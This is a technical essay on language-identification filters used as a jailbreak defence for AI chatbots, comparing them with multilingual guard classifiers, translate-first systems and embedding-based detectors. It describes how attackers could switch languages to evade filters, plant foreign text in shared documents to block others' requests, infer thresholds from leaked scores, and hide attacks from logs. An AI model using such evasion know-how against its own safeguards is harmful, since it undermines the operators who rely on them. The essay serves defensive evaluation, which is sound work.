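Critics can object that a language filter denies people a service because of what others have done in their language. It mostly affects people whose languages developers have already neglected. Blocking can also prolong that neglect, because an operator that blocks Swahili collects no Swahili conversations it could use to improve the service.

The operator can reply that letting people in without adequate safety checks isn't fair to them either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* provides evidence for this by testing guard models on hateful statements that contain no slurs or open insults. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 9% of them in English and 77% in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard missed 0.7% and 40%.

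Qwen3Guard also wrongly flagged fewer harmless statements in romanised Hindi than in English, 20% against 26%. An operator that counted only wrongly flagged messages would conclude that Hindi speakers were treated well, even though the model was failing to recognise hate directed at people. The gap is too large to dismiss, although two of the paper's three authors work for an online-safety company and the tests covered hate speech, which the guard models weren't designed to detect.

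The evidence shows that people can be less safe in some languages, but not that blocking those languages would be better for them. Suppose three in 10,000 ordinary Swahili conversations led to a harmful answer, compared with one in 10,000 in English. Blocking Swahili would prevent those three harmful answers but deny users a safe answer in the other 9,997 conversations. Few of those users would want this protection, even though the risk is three times higher than in English.

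The reply also depends on the operator's system being weaker in the blocked language, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer unsafe answers in Bengali than in English in the tests described earlier. An operator that has never tested a language doesn't know whether its users would be less safe. That uncertainty may justify caution in a service that gives medical advice, where a badly worded answer about a dose could injure someone, but it is a weak reason to refuse a question about a parcel.

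Two measurements would settle much of the dispute in a particular case. The first is how often the system gives harmful or seriously wrong answers to ordinary requests in the language, compared with English. The second is how many blocked users can get the same help another way, perhaps by writing in a supported language or speaking to staff. The case for blocking is strong if the answers are dangerous and help is easy to find elsewhere. If the answers are mostly sound and the chatbot is the only way to reach the service, the operator should pay for better checks instead. The number of attacks the filter stops also matters, but it doesn't measure whether blocking is good for the people turned away.

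### What the user sees after a block

A useful refusal names the supported languages and offers another way to get help. NVIDIA's toolkit matches its refusals to the detected language, but the built-in messages were written for unsafe content and don't mention language. Operators can reword each message, and should do so for language blocks.

Replying only in the detected language would make a false block worse. If the identifier mistakes an English question for Danish, the customer gets a refusal in Danish. A short message in both the detected language and a supported one is safer.

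The message can also ask the customer to rephrase in a full sentence. In Blodgett and O'Connor's results, Twitter's identifier recognised as English 54% of the African-American-aligned tweets with up to five words and 88% of those with six to ten. Asking for more words would therefore help many customers whose short messages were wrongly blocked. The message shouldn't ask for "proper English", because that would blame dialect speakers for the identifier's mistake.

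If the second attempt fails too, the customer needs a way past the identifier. A button marked "This is in English" could send the message to a person or to the safety classifier. It shouldn't send the message straight to the model, because an attacker can press it too. If a customer can't write in a supported language, it's better to route the message to staff or to a classifier that covers the customer's language.

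### Blocking someone else's request

An attacker might be able to make the filter block someone else's request. Suppose a company's assistant summarises shared documents, and its filter allows only English. Someone who can edit a report adds a paragraph in another language. When a colleague asks for a summary, the filter checks the question and the report together and blocks the request. This is an inference from how filters treat mixed text, not a reported attack, but it would require no technical skill. A foreign-language quotation included for innocent reasons could also cause the request to be blocked.

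The operator can prevent this by checking the user's question separately from the documents. The system can then leave out any document passage in an unsupported language, answer from the rest and tell the user what it omitted. It should also record which document contained the passage, so that staff can see whether one file or one editor keeps causing blocks. Raising the minimum length at which a foreign passage is flagged would help with short quotations, but an attacker could write a longer passage.

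If the filter checks the whole history of a shared conversation each time, an attacker could block everyone's later messages by posting one message in an unsupported language. The software should remove a blocked message from the history before it checks the next one. Operators also shouldn't suspend accounts automatically after repeated language blocks, because someone else may have caused them.

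### What a refusal reveals

If a refusal names the supported languages, attackers learn which languages pass the filter. Hiding the list would achieve little, because anyone can discover it by sending a harmless sentence in each language. Honest users need the list, so the operator may as well publish it.

CrowdStrike's sample report, described earlier, gives the application the policy name and a score for each language. If the application passed all this to the user, an attacker could infer the threshold from far fewer attempts and adjust a prompt accordingly. This risk is also an inference. The application can avoid it by keeping the full report on the server and sending the user only a fixed message.

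In CrowdStrike's browser product, an operator can also display the software's summary of what it detected. The summary may reveal which detector acted, so a custom message is safer. Using the same wording for every detector would reveal the least, but honest customers wouldn't know whether the language or the content was the problem. A clear message about language is worth the small amount it reveals, provided that messages about the safety classifier's decisions are less detailed. Limiting repeated attempts makes the remaining information harder to exploit.

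### Attacks missing from the log

An early block can also hide an attack from the operator. If CrowdStrike's language detector blocks a prompt before the other checks have run, the log may record the unsupported language but not the jailbreak, malicious link or stolen password that the prompt also contained. This effect on the log is inferred from the documented early stop.

A blocked prompt does no direct damage, but the operator can't tell whether 400 blocks came from 400 confused customers or included a persistent attacker testing the system. The operator also can't estimate what share of prompts in unsupported languages are attacks, which it needs for the cost rule given earlier. An attacker who realised this could run early experiments in an unsupported language to keep them out of the record of attacks.

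An operator can check its installation on CrowdStrike's test page with a harmless message that should trigger two detectors, such as a Russian sentence containing an invented email address. If the result lists only the language, the block has hidden the other finding. In that case, the operator can send copies of blocked prompts to the remaining detectors after the user has received the refusal, which adds no delay for the user. Checking only a random sample would reduce the cost and still show roughly how many of the blocked prompts were attacks.

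## How much protection does the filter add, and how does it compare with alternatives?

No published experiment appears to have measured how much a language filter reduces successful jailbreaks. An estimate has to start from how many attacks arrive in each language, how often they would succeed without the filter, and what attackers do after the filter blocks them.

### What the filter stops in 100,000 prompts

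Suppose an English-only shop receives 100,000 prompts. Its filter blocks 95% of the prompts in other languages and wrongly blocks 1% of those in English. These numbers are invented.

| | Prompts | Attacks | Prompts blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsupported languages | 3,000 | 30 | 2,850 | 28.5 |
| English | 97,000 | 97 | 970 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 127 | 3,820 | 29.5 |

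The filter stops about 23% of the attacks. For each attack it stops, it also blocks about 129 harmless prompts.

The 23% figure depends heavily on the assumption that attacks are ten times as common in the unsupported languages (1% of prompts) as in English (0.1%). If attacks made up 0.1% of prompts in both groups, the filter would block 3.8% of all prompts and stop 3.8% of attacks, the same result as blocking that many prompts at random.

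Attackers can also switch languages. If all 127 attacks are in English, the filter stops about one, and only because the identifier mislabels it.

### When blocked attackers switch to English

These percentages count attempts, many of which would have failed anyway. A filter that stops almost no attempts after attackers switch can still prevent harm if their new attempts succeed less often. Let $A_u$ and $A_s$ be the numbers of attacks in unsupported and supported languages, $s_u$ and $s_s$ their success rates, and $e$ the share of supported-language prompts that the filter wrongly blocks. The expected number of successful attacks is

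$$\text{without the filter:}\quad A_u s_u + A_s s_s$$

$$\text{with it, after everyone switches:}\quad (1-e)(A_u + A_s)\,s_s$$

The table applies this to a million prompts, ten times the shop's traffic. The first row uses the invented success rates from the earlier Zulu example. The last row uses the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Grok in Bengali and English, without an operator's classifier in front of the model.

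| Success rate in unsupported languages | Success rate in English | Successes without filter | With filter, nobody switches | With filter, everyone switches |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 0.5% | 28.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 12% | 22% | 249 | 213 | 277 |

If the system is much weaker in the unsupported languages, the filter prevents 78% of successful attacks even when every attacker switches to a supported one. If the system is equally safe in all languages, switching reduces that figure to 1%. If it is weaker in English, the filter increases the number of successful attacks by pushing attackers towards English.

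In all three cases, the filter blocks about 38,000 harmless prompts per million. Once everyone has switched, it blocks about 1,700 harmless prompts for each successful attack it prevents in the first case, and about 600,000 in the second. The earlier example treated one successful attack as 10,000 times as harmful as a false block. By that standard, and if all false blocks were equally harmful, the filter would be worth having only in the first case.

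Nobody seems to have studied how many attackers would switch to English to get past the filter. Switching is easy, since free software translates most languages into English, and it may not make their jailbreaks much less successful. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested AI agents over several turns and found that other languages did not consistently make jailbreaks more successful than English did.

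### The nearest published experiment

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of filter in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. As part of their experiment, they translated unsafe English requests into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, then sent both the originals and the translations to three models without any filter. Comparing the results across languages gives a rough idea of what an attacker would lose by returning to English.

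Each request was translated twice, with Google Translate and with M2M100, a smaller open translation model. The table shows how many of 500 requests from the study's most varied collection succeeded against Qwen3-4B.

| Language | M2M100 translation | Google translation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Russian | 119 | 66 |
| Chinese | 107 | 44 |
| Arabic | 69 | 74 |

In English, 46 of the 500 requests succeeded. If an attacker who used M2M100 to translate the requests into Russian then repeated each one in English, a perfect English-only filter would therefore reduce their successes from 119 to 46. It would not reduce the successes of an attacker who used Google Translate for Chinese. Translation quality mattered as much as the language, so an operator who tests with only one translator could badly misjudge how much protection the filter adds.

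All three models, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5, are small or old, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest current models. Some of those show no gap between languages in the tests described earlier.

### Translating before classifying

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) applied the translate-first approach described earlier to 132 languages. The system identifies the language of the text, then sends English straight to the classifier and everything else through a translation model first. The classifier writes a short assessment, then labels the text safe or unsafe and names the type of harm.

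Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on too little harmful text to translate it well, so they trained theirs further on translations of harmful material. This raised its BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100) from 3.6 to 19.1 in languages new to the model and from 22.6 to 39.7 in languages it already supported.

The full X-Guard system was right 97.2% of the time on 500 English texts, but only 70.4% of the time when those texts and their translations were tested across 132 languages. Across those languages, it missed 35% of unsafe texts and flagged 23% of safe ones. The X-Guard paper attributes low scores in several languages to failed translations. Accuracy was low even in French, a widely spoken language, where X-Guard was right 70% of the time, compared with 87% for Llama Guard 3. In Hindi, X-Guard was more accurate,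 at 85% compared with 73%.

At these error rates, X-Guard would catch about 19 or 20 of the 30 attacks among the shop's 3,000 prompts in unsupported languages, and would flag 683 harmless prompts. The language filter blocks 28 or 29 of the attacks, about nine more than X-Guard would, but it also blocks 2,822 harmless prompts, about 2,100 more. X-Guard would also keep working if attackers switched to English, whereas the language filter would then stop almost nothing.

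This comparison probably makes X-Guard look better than it is, because the test texts were answers from a model with its refusals removed, and an openly harmful answer is easier to recognise than a disguised request. In a separate test on 100 prompts, half of them harmful and each mixing several languages, X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 62% correctly.

Translation adds a second point of failure, because the classifier can't detect harmful content that the translator has dropped. Upadhayay and Behzadan call their system a proof of concept that needs more training before anyone uses it in a product.

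### Multilingual safety classifiers

A multilingual classifier reads the original text, so translation errors can affect it only through its training data. A language model translated PolyGuard's training data. The training data for HaloGuard, a newer classifier that checks only prompts, includes English examples translated into 46 other languages.

An early version of the classifier described in *HaloGuard 1.0* became a crude language filter. The developers had translated only the harmful examples, so almost every training prompt in Chinese or Hindi was an attack. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a warning sign, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence.

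The developers then translated each harmful prompt along with a harmless one on the same topic that used similar vocabulary. Every language now appeared in both harmful and harmless prompts, so the classifier could no longer tell the two apart by script. The developers also had to limit the number of translated examples, because an early mixture with too many harmless translations had made the classifier miss more attacks in English.

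The final training data still isn't balanced across languages. In English, 45% of the examples are harmful, compared with 25% to 36% in the other language groups. The classifier could therefore learn to treat non-English prompts as slightly more likely to be safe, the reverse of the original bias. An operator can check for either bias by sending harmless and harmful sentences in several scripts and comparing the error rates.

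Quality control of the translations was also weakest in some of the languages that most needed it. The developers used a language model to check that translations preserved the harmful meaning, but in a trial with Amharic it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. They turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. For Hindi, they told the translator to use only Devanagari, so the translated examples don't prepare HaloGuard for Hindi written in Latin letters.

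The 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven collections of prompts, and the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 92.1. PolyGuard scored 87.0 and the best version of Qwen3Guard 86.2. These results come from HaloGuard's developers, who say they evaluated the final model mainly in English, so the averages are little evidence of how well it works in Zulu. Their report gives the larger model's false-positive rate as 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in the results.

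*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports worse results for the two older classifiers. Its test used hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as ones that quoted an insult in order to object to it. The table gives percentages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
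|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 | 24.3 | 61.2 | 5.7 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |

PolyGuard missed far fewer hateful statements than Qwen3Guard, partly because it flagged far more statements overall, including harmless ones. A fairer comparison is how often each classifier scores a hateful statement higher than a harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. In English, the figure was 84% for Qwen3Guard and 87% for PolyGuard. Both fell to 59% in Arabic and 54% in romanised Hindi.

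PolyGuard's developers trained it on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, so a classifier doesn't necessarily work well in every language its vendor lists. Using a larger model also helped little in these two languages. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average in the other nine languages from 65% to 81%, but the gain was only four points in Arabic and zero in romanised Hindi.

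A more specialised classifier detects only jailbreaks. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, trained one to place jailbreaks with the same purpose close together in its internal representation, whatever their language, and far from harmless prompts. They report an F1 of 98.5% in 11 languages and 97.1% in languages it wasn't trained on. Their collection contained only 1,239 jailbreaks, translated from English, so it may not resemble what native speakers would write.

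### Comparing a prompt with known attacks

Alanova and colleagues built their filter around embeddings, vectors that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar vectors. A multilingual embedding model gives a Russian sentence and its English translation nearly the same vector. The filter stores the vectors of 13,811 known attacks in English and compares each new prompt with all of them. If $f(x)$ is the vector of prompt $x$ and $C$ the set of stored vectors, the prompt's score is its similarity to the closest known attack:

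$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x) \cdot c$$

The filter blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. It needs no translation or training, and an operator can add a new attack by storing one more vector.

With the threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, the filter caught 79% to 92% of attacks in a collection where most attacks followed familiar patterns, and 3% to 6% in the most varied collection. The low rate was due to unfamiliar attacks rather than unfamiliar languages, since the filter did no better there in English than in the other languages.

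The researchers also counted successful attacks with and without the filter. The average reduction ranged from 96% in the first collection to 19% in the most varied one. The 96% figure is suspect because the published success rates imply that only 8 of the 500 attacks in one Russian version got past the filter, yet when the filter was set to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, it caught fewer than a quarter of those attacks. The 96% reduction evidently came from a much looser threshold. In another of the paper's tests on the same collection, the filter caught 98% of English attacks but flagged 80% of harmless prompts.

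Neither part of the experiment let attackers adapt. Someone who rewrites a blocked prompt until it no longer resembles a stored attack would probably get past this filter in any language.

### Using the model's own representations

Each layer of a language model represents the prompt as vectors, and in some middle layers a sentence and its translation have very similar vectors. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) used this similarity in *OMNIGUARD* to detect harmful prompts in many languages with a very small classifier.

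They first looked for the layer that depends least on language. For $N$ English sentences with vectors $e_i$ and translations with vectors $l_i$, they calculated

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i, l_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(e_i, l_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translation of a different one. A high $U$ means that the layer represents meaning more than language. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 was the best. A small neural network then learned to recognise harm from that layer's vectors, using 2,800 English examples and their translations.

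The classifier was right 86.2% of the time across 53 human languages, even though its training covered only about half of them. It was right 73.1% of the time on English text encoded in 20 different ways, which a language filter can't label. On six multilingual collections, it averaged 86.4%, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, but PolyGuard did better on some of them, including one of Ukrainian text.

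The small network reuses calculations the model has to make anyway. Verma and colleagues say this makes it about 120 times as fast as the next fastest classifier they tested. The operator needs access to the model's internal vectors, so a business that rents a model can use this method only if the provider offers it.

The approaches compare as follows on coverage and cost.

| Approach | Languages covered or tested | Extra work for each prompt | Works with a rented model |
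|---|---|---|---|
| Language filter | 20 to over 2,000 labels | a small identifier | yes |
| Translation, then classifier (X-Guard) | 132 | a translator and a classifier, 3.7 billion parameters in all | yes |
| Multilingual classifier (HaloGuard) | 46, plus English | one model of 0.8 or 4 billion parameters | yes |
| Stored attacks | 4 | one embedding and 13,811 comparisons | yes |
| Internal representations (OmniGuard) | 53, plus 20 encodings | a very small network | only with access to its internals |

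The language filter takes little compute, and its identifier can recognise far more languages than the classifiers were tested in. But it is the only one of the five that is not designed to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Using the detected language to choose the checks

An operator can use the detected language to choose how to check a prompt, and block the prompt only if it fails that check. Upadhayay and Behzadan use the detected language to decide whether a text needs translating, and they suggest choosing a specialised translator for each language.

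Language identification mistakes do less damage if the system translates non-English prompts instead of refusing them. If it labels an English question as Danish, the customer only waits for an unnecessary translation. The opposite mistake remains a risk, because a Zulu prompt labelled as English would go to the English classifier untranslated.

In the shop's case, 3,820 prompts would get an extra check instead of being blocked. Even if that check cost ten times as much as the usual one, the total cost of checking would rise by only about 38%.

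Language can also serve as one piece of evidence about risk. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged prompt is an attack:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The last fraction and the classifier's reliability both differ by language. The table combines the shop's invented attack rates with X-Guard's error rates. In English, X-Guard missed 4% of unsafe texts and flagged about 1% of safe ones.

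| | Share that are attacks | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks | Share of unflagged prompts that are attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsupported languages | 1% | 2.8% | 0.46% |
| English | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.004% |

Attacks are ten times as common in the unsupported languages, but a flag there is less likely to be right because the classifier flags so many harmless texts. It would make sense to block flagged prompts more readily in English and to send those in the unsupported languages to a second classifier or a person. About one in 220 unflagged prompts in the unsupported languages is still an attack, so in those conversations the operator might also check the model's answers more strictly or stop the model from using tools such as email.

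The attack rates have to come from the operator's own records, and they will change as attackers do. The operator also shouldn't give language so much weight that it can cause a block by itself. The early HaloGuard made that mistake, and repeating it would again block the customer asking about a parcel in Portuguese.

### How to test a filter properly

A sound test sends the same harmful requests through the system with and without the filter. Everything else, including the safety classifier and any check on the model's answer, should stay in place, because the filter adds no protection against attacks that the classifier would have caught anyway. Each request should run several times, since a model can refuse once and comply the next time.

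For fixed requests, the operator can measure attack success with and without the filter in one run by setting the filter to flag prompts instead of blocking them. Every harmful answer counts as a successful attack without the filter, and the filter would have prevented those whose prompts it flagged. However, this test can never show that the filter does harm, because it can't show what an attacker would have done after a block.

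A second part of the test therefore needs testers who adapt their prompts. The operator could randomly assign them to a system with or without the filter, give them all the same harmful goals and number of attempts, and let them use any language. They should see the same refusal messages as real users. Some should be native speakers of the languages in which the model is weakest, because Zulu speakers did much better than machine translation in Marx and Dunaiski's study. The operator would then compare the share of goals each group achieves within the allowed attempts.

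If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success if each attempt succeeds 8% of the time, but only a 5% chance if each succeeds 0.5% of the time. Forcing attackers out of a language in which the model's defences are very weak can therefore add a lot of protection. If the success rate is 5% in every language, the filter only wastes one attempt, which lowers the attacker's chance from 40% to 37%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which repeated attempts at one goal aren't really, so it is better to measure the filter's effect than to calculate it.

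Smaller effects take more requests to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a test needs about 110 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the jailbreak success rate from 8% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 in each group. A filter can't add much protection to a model that is already very safe, so the operator may never be able to show that the filter helps.

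The test also needs harmless prompts in every language customers use, written by people who speak that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends including romanised and mixed-language text, and keeping the test cases out of training data. For a language filter, the test should also include plenty of short replies, since these cause many of the false blocks. The paper advises reporting each language's error rate with its margin of error and number of cases. A single figure for the gap between the best and worst languages is much less reliable. In the paper's simulations, where the true gap was 10 points, 95% intervals calculated by a common method contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

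The operator should run the same test on at least one alternative, such as translating the prompts and passing them through a classifier. It should then compare the options on otherwise successful attacks prevented before and after attackers adapt, false blocks in each supported language, and harmless prompts blocked in each unsupported one. For the shop's filter, reporting only "29 attacks stopped" would leave out the 3,790 harmless prompts it also blocked.
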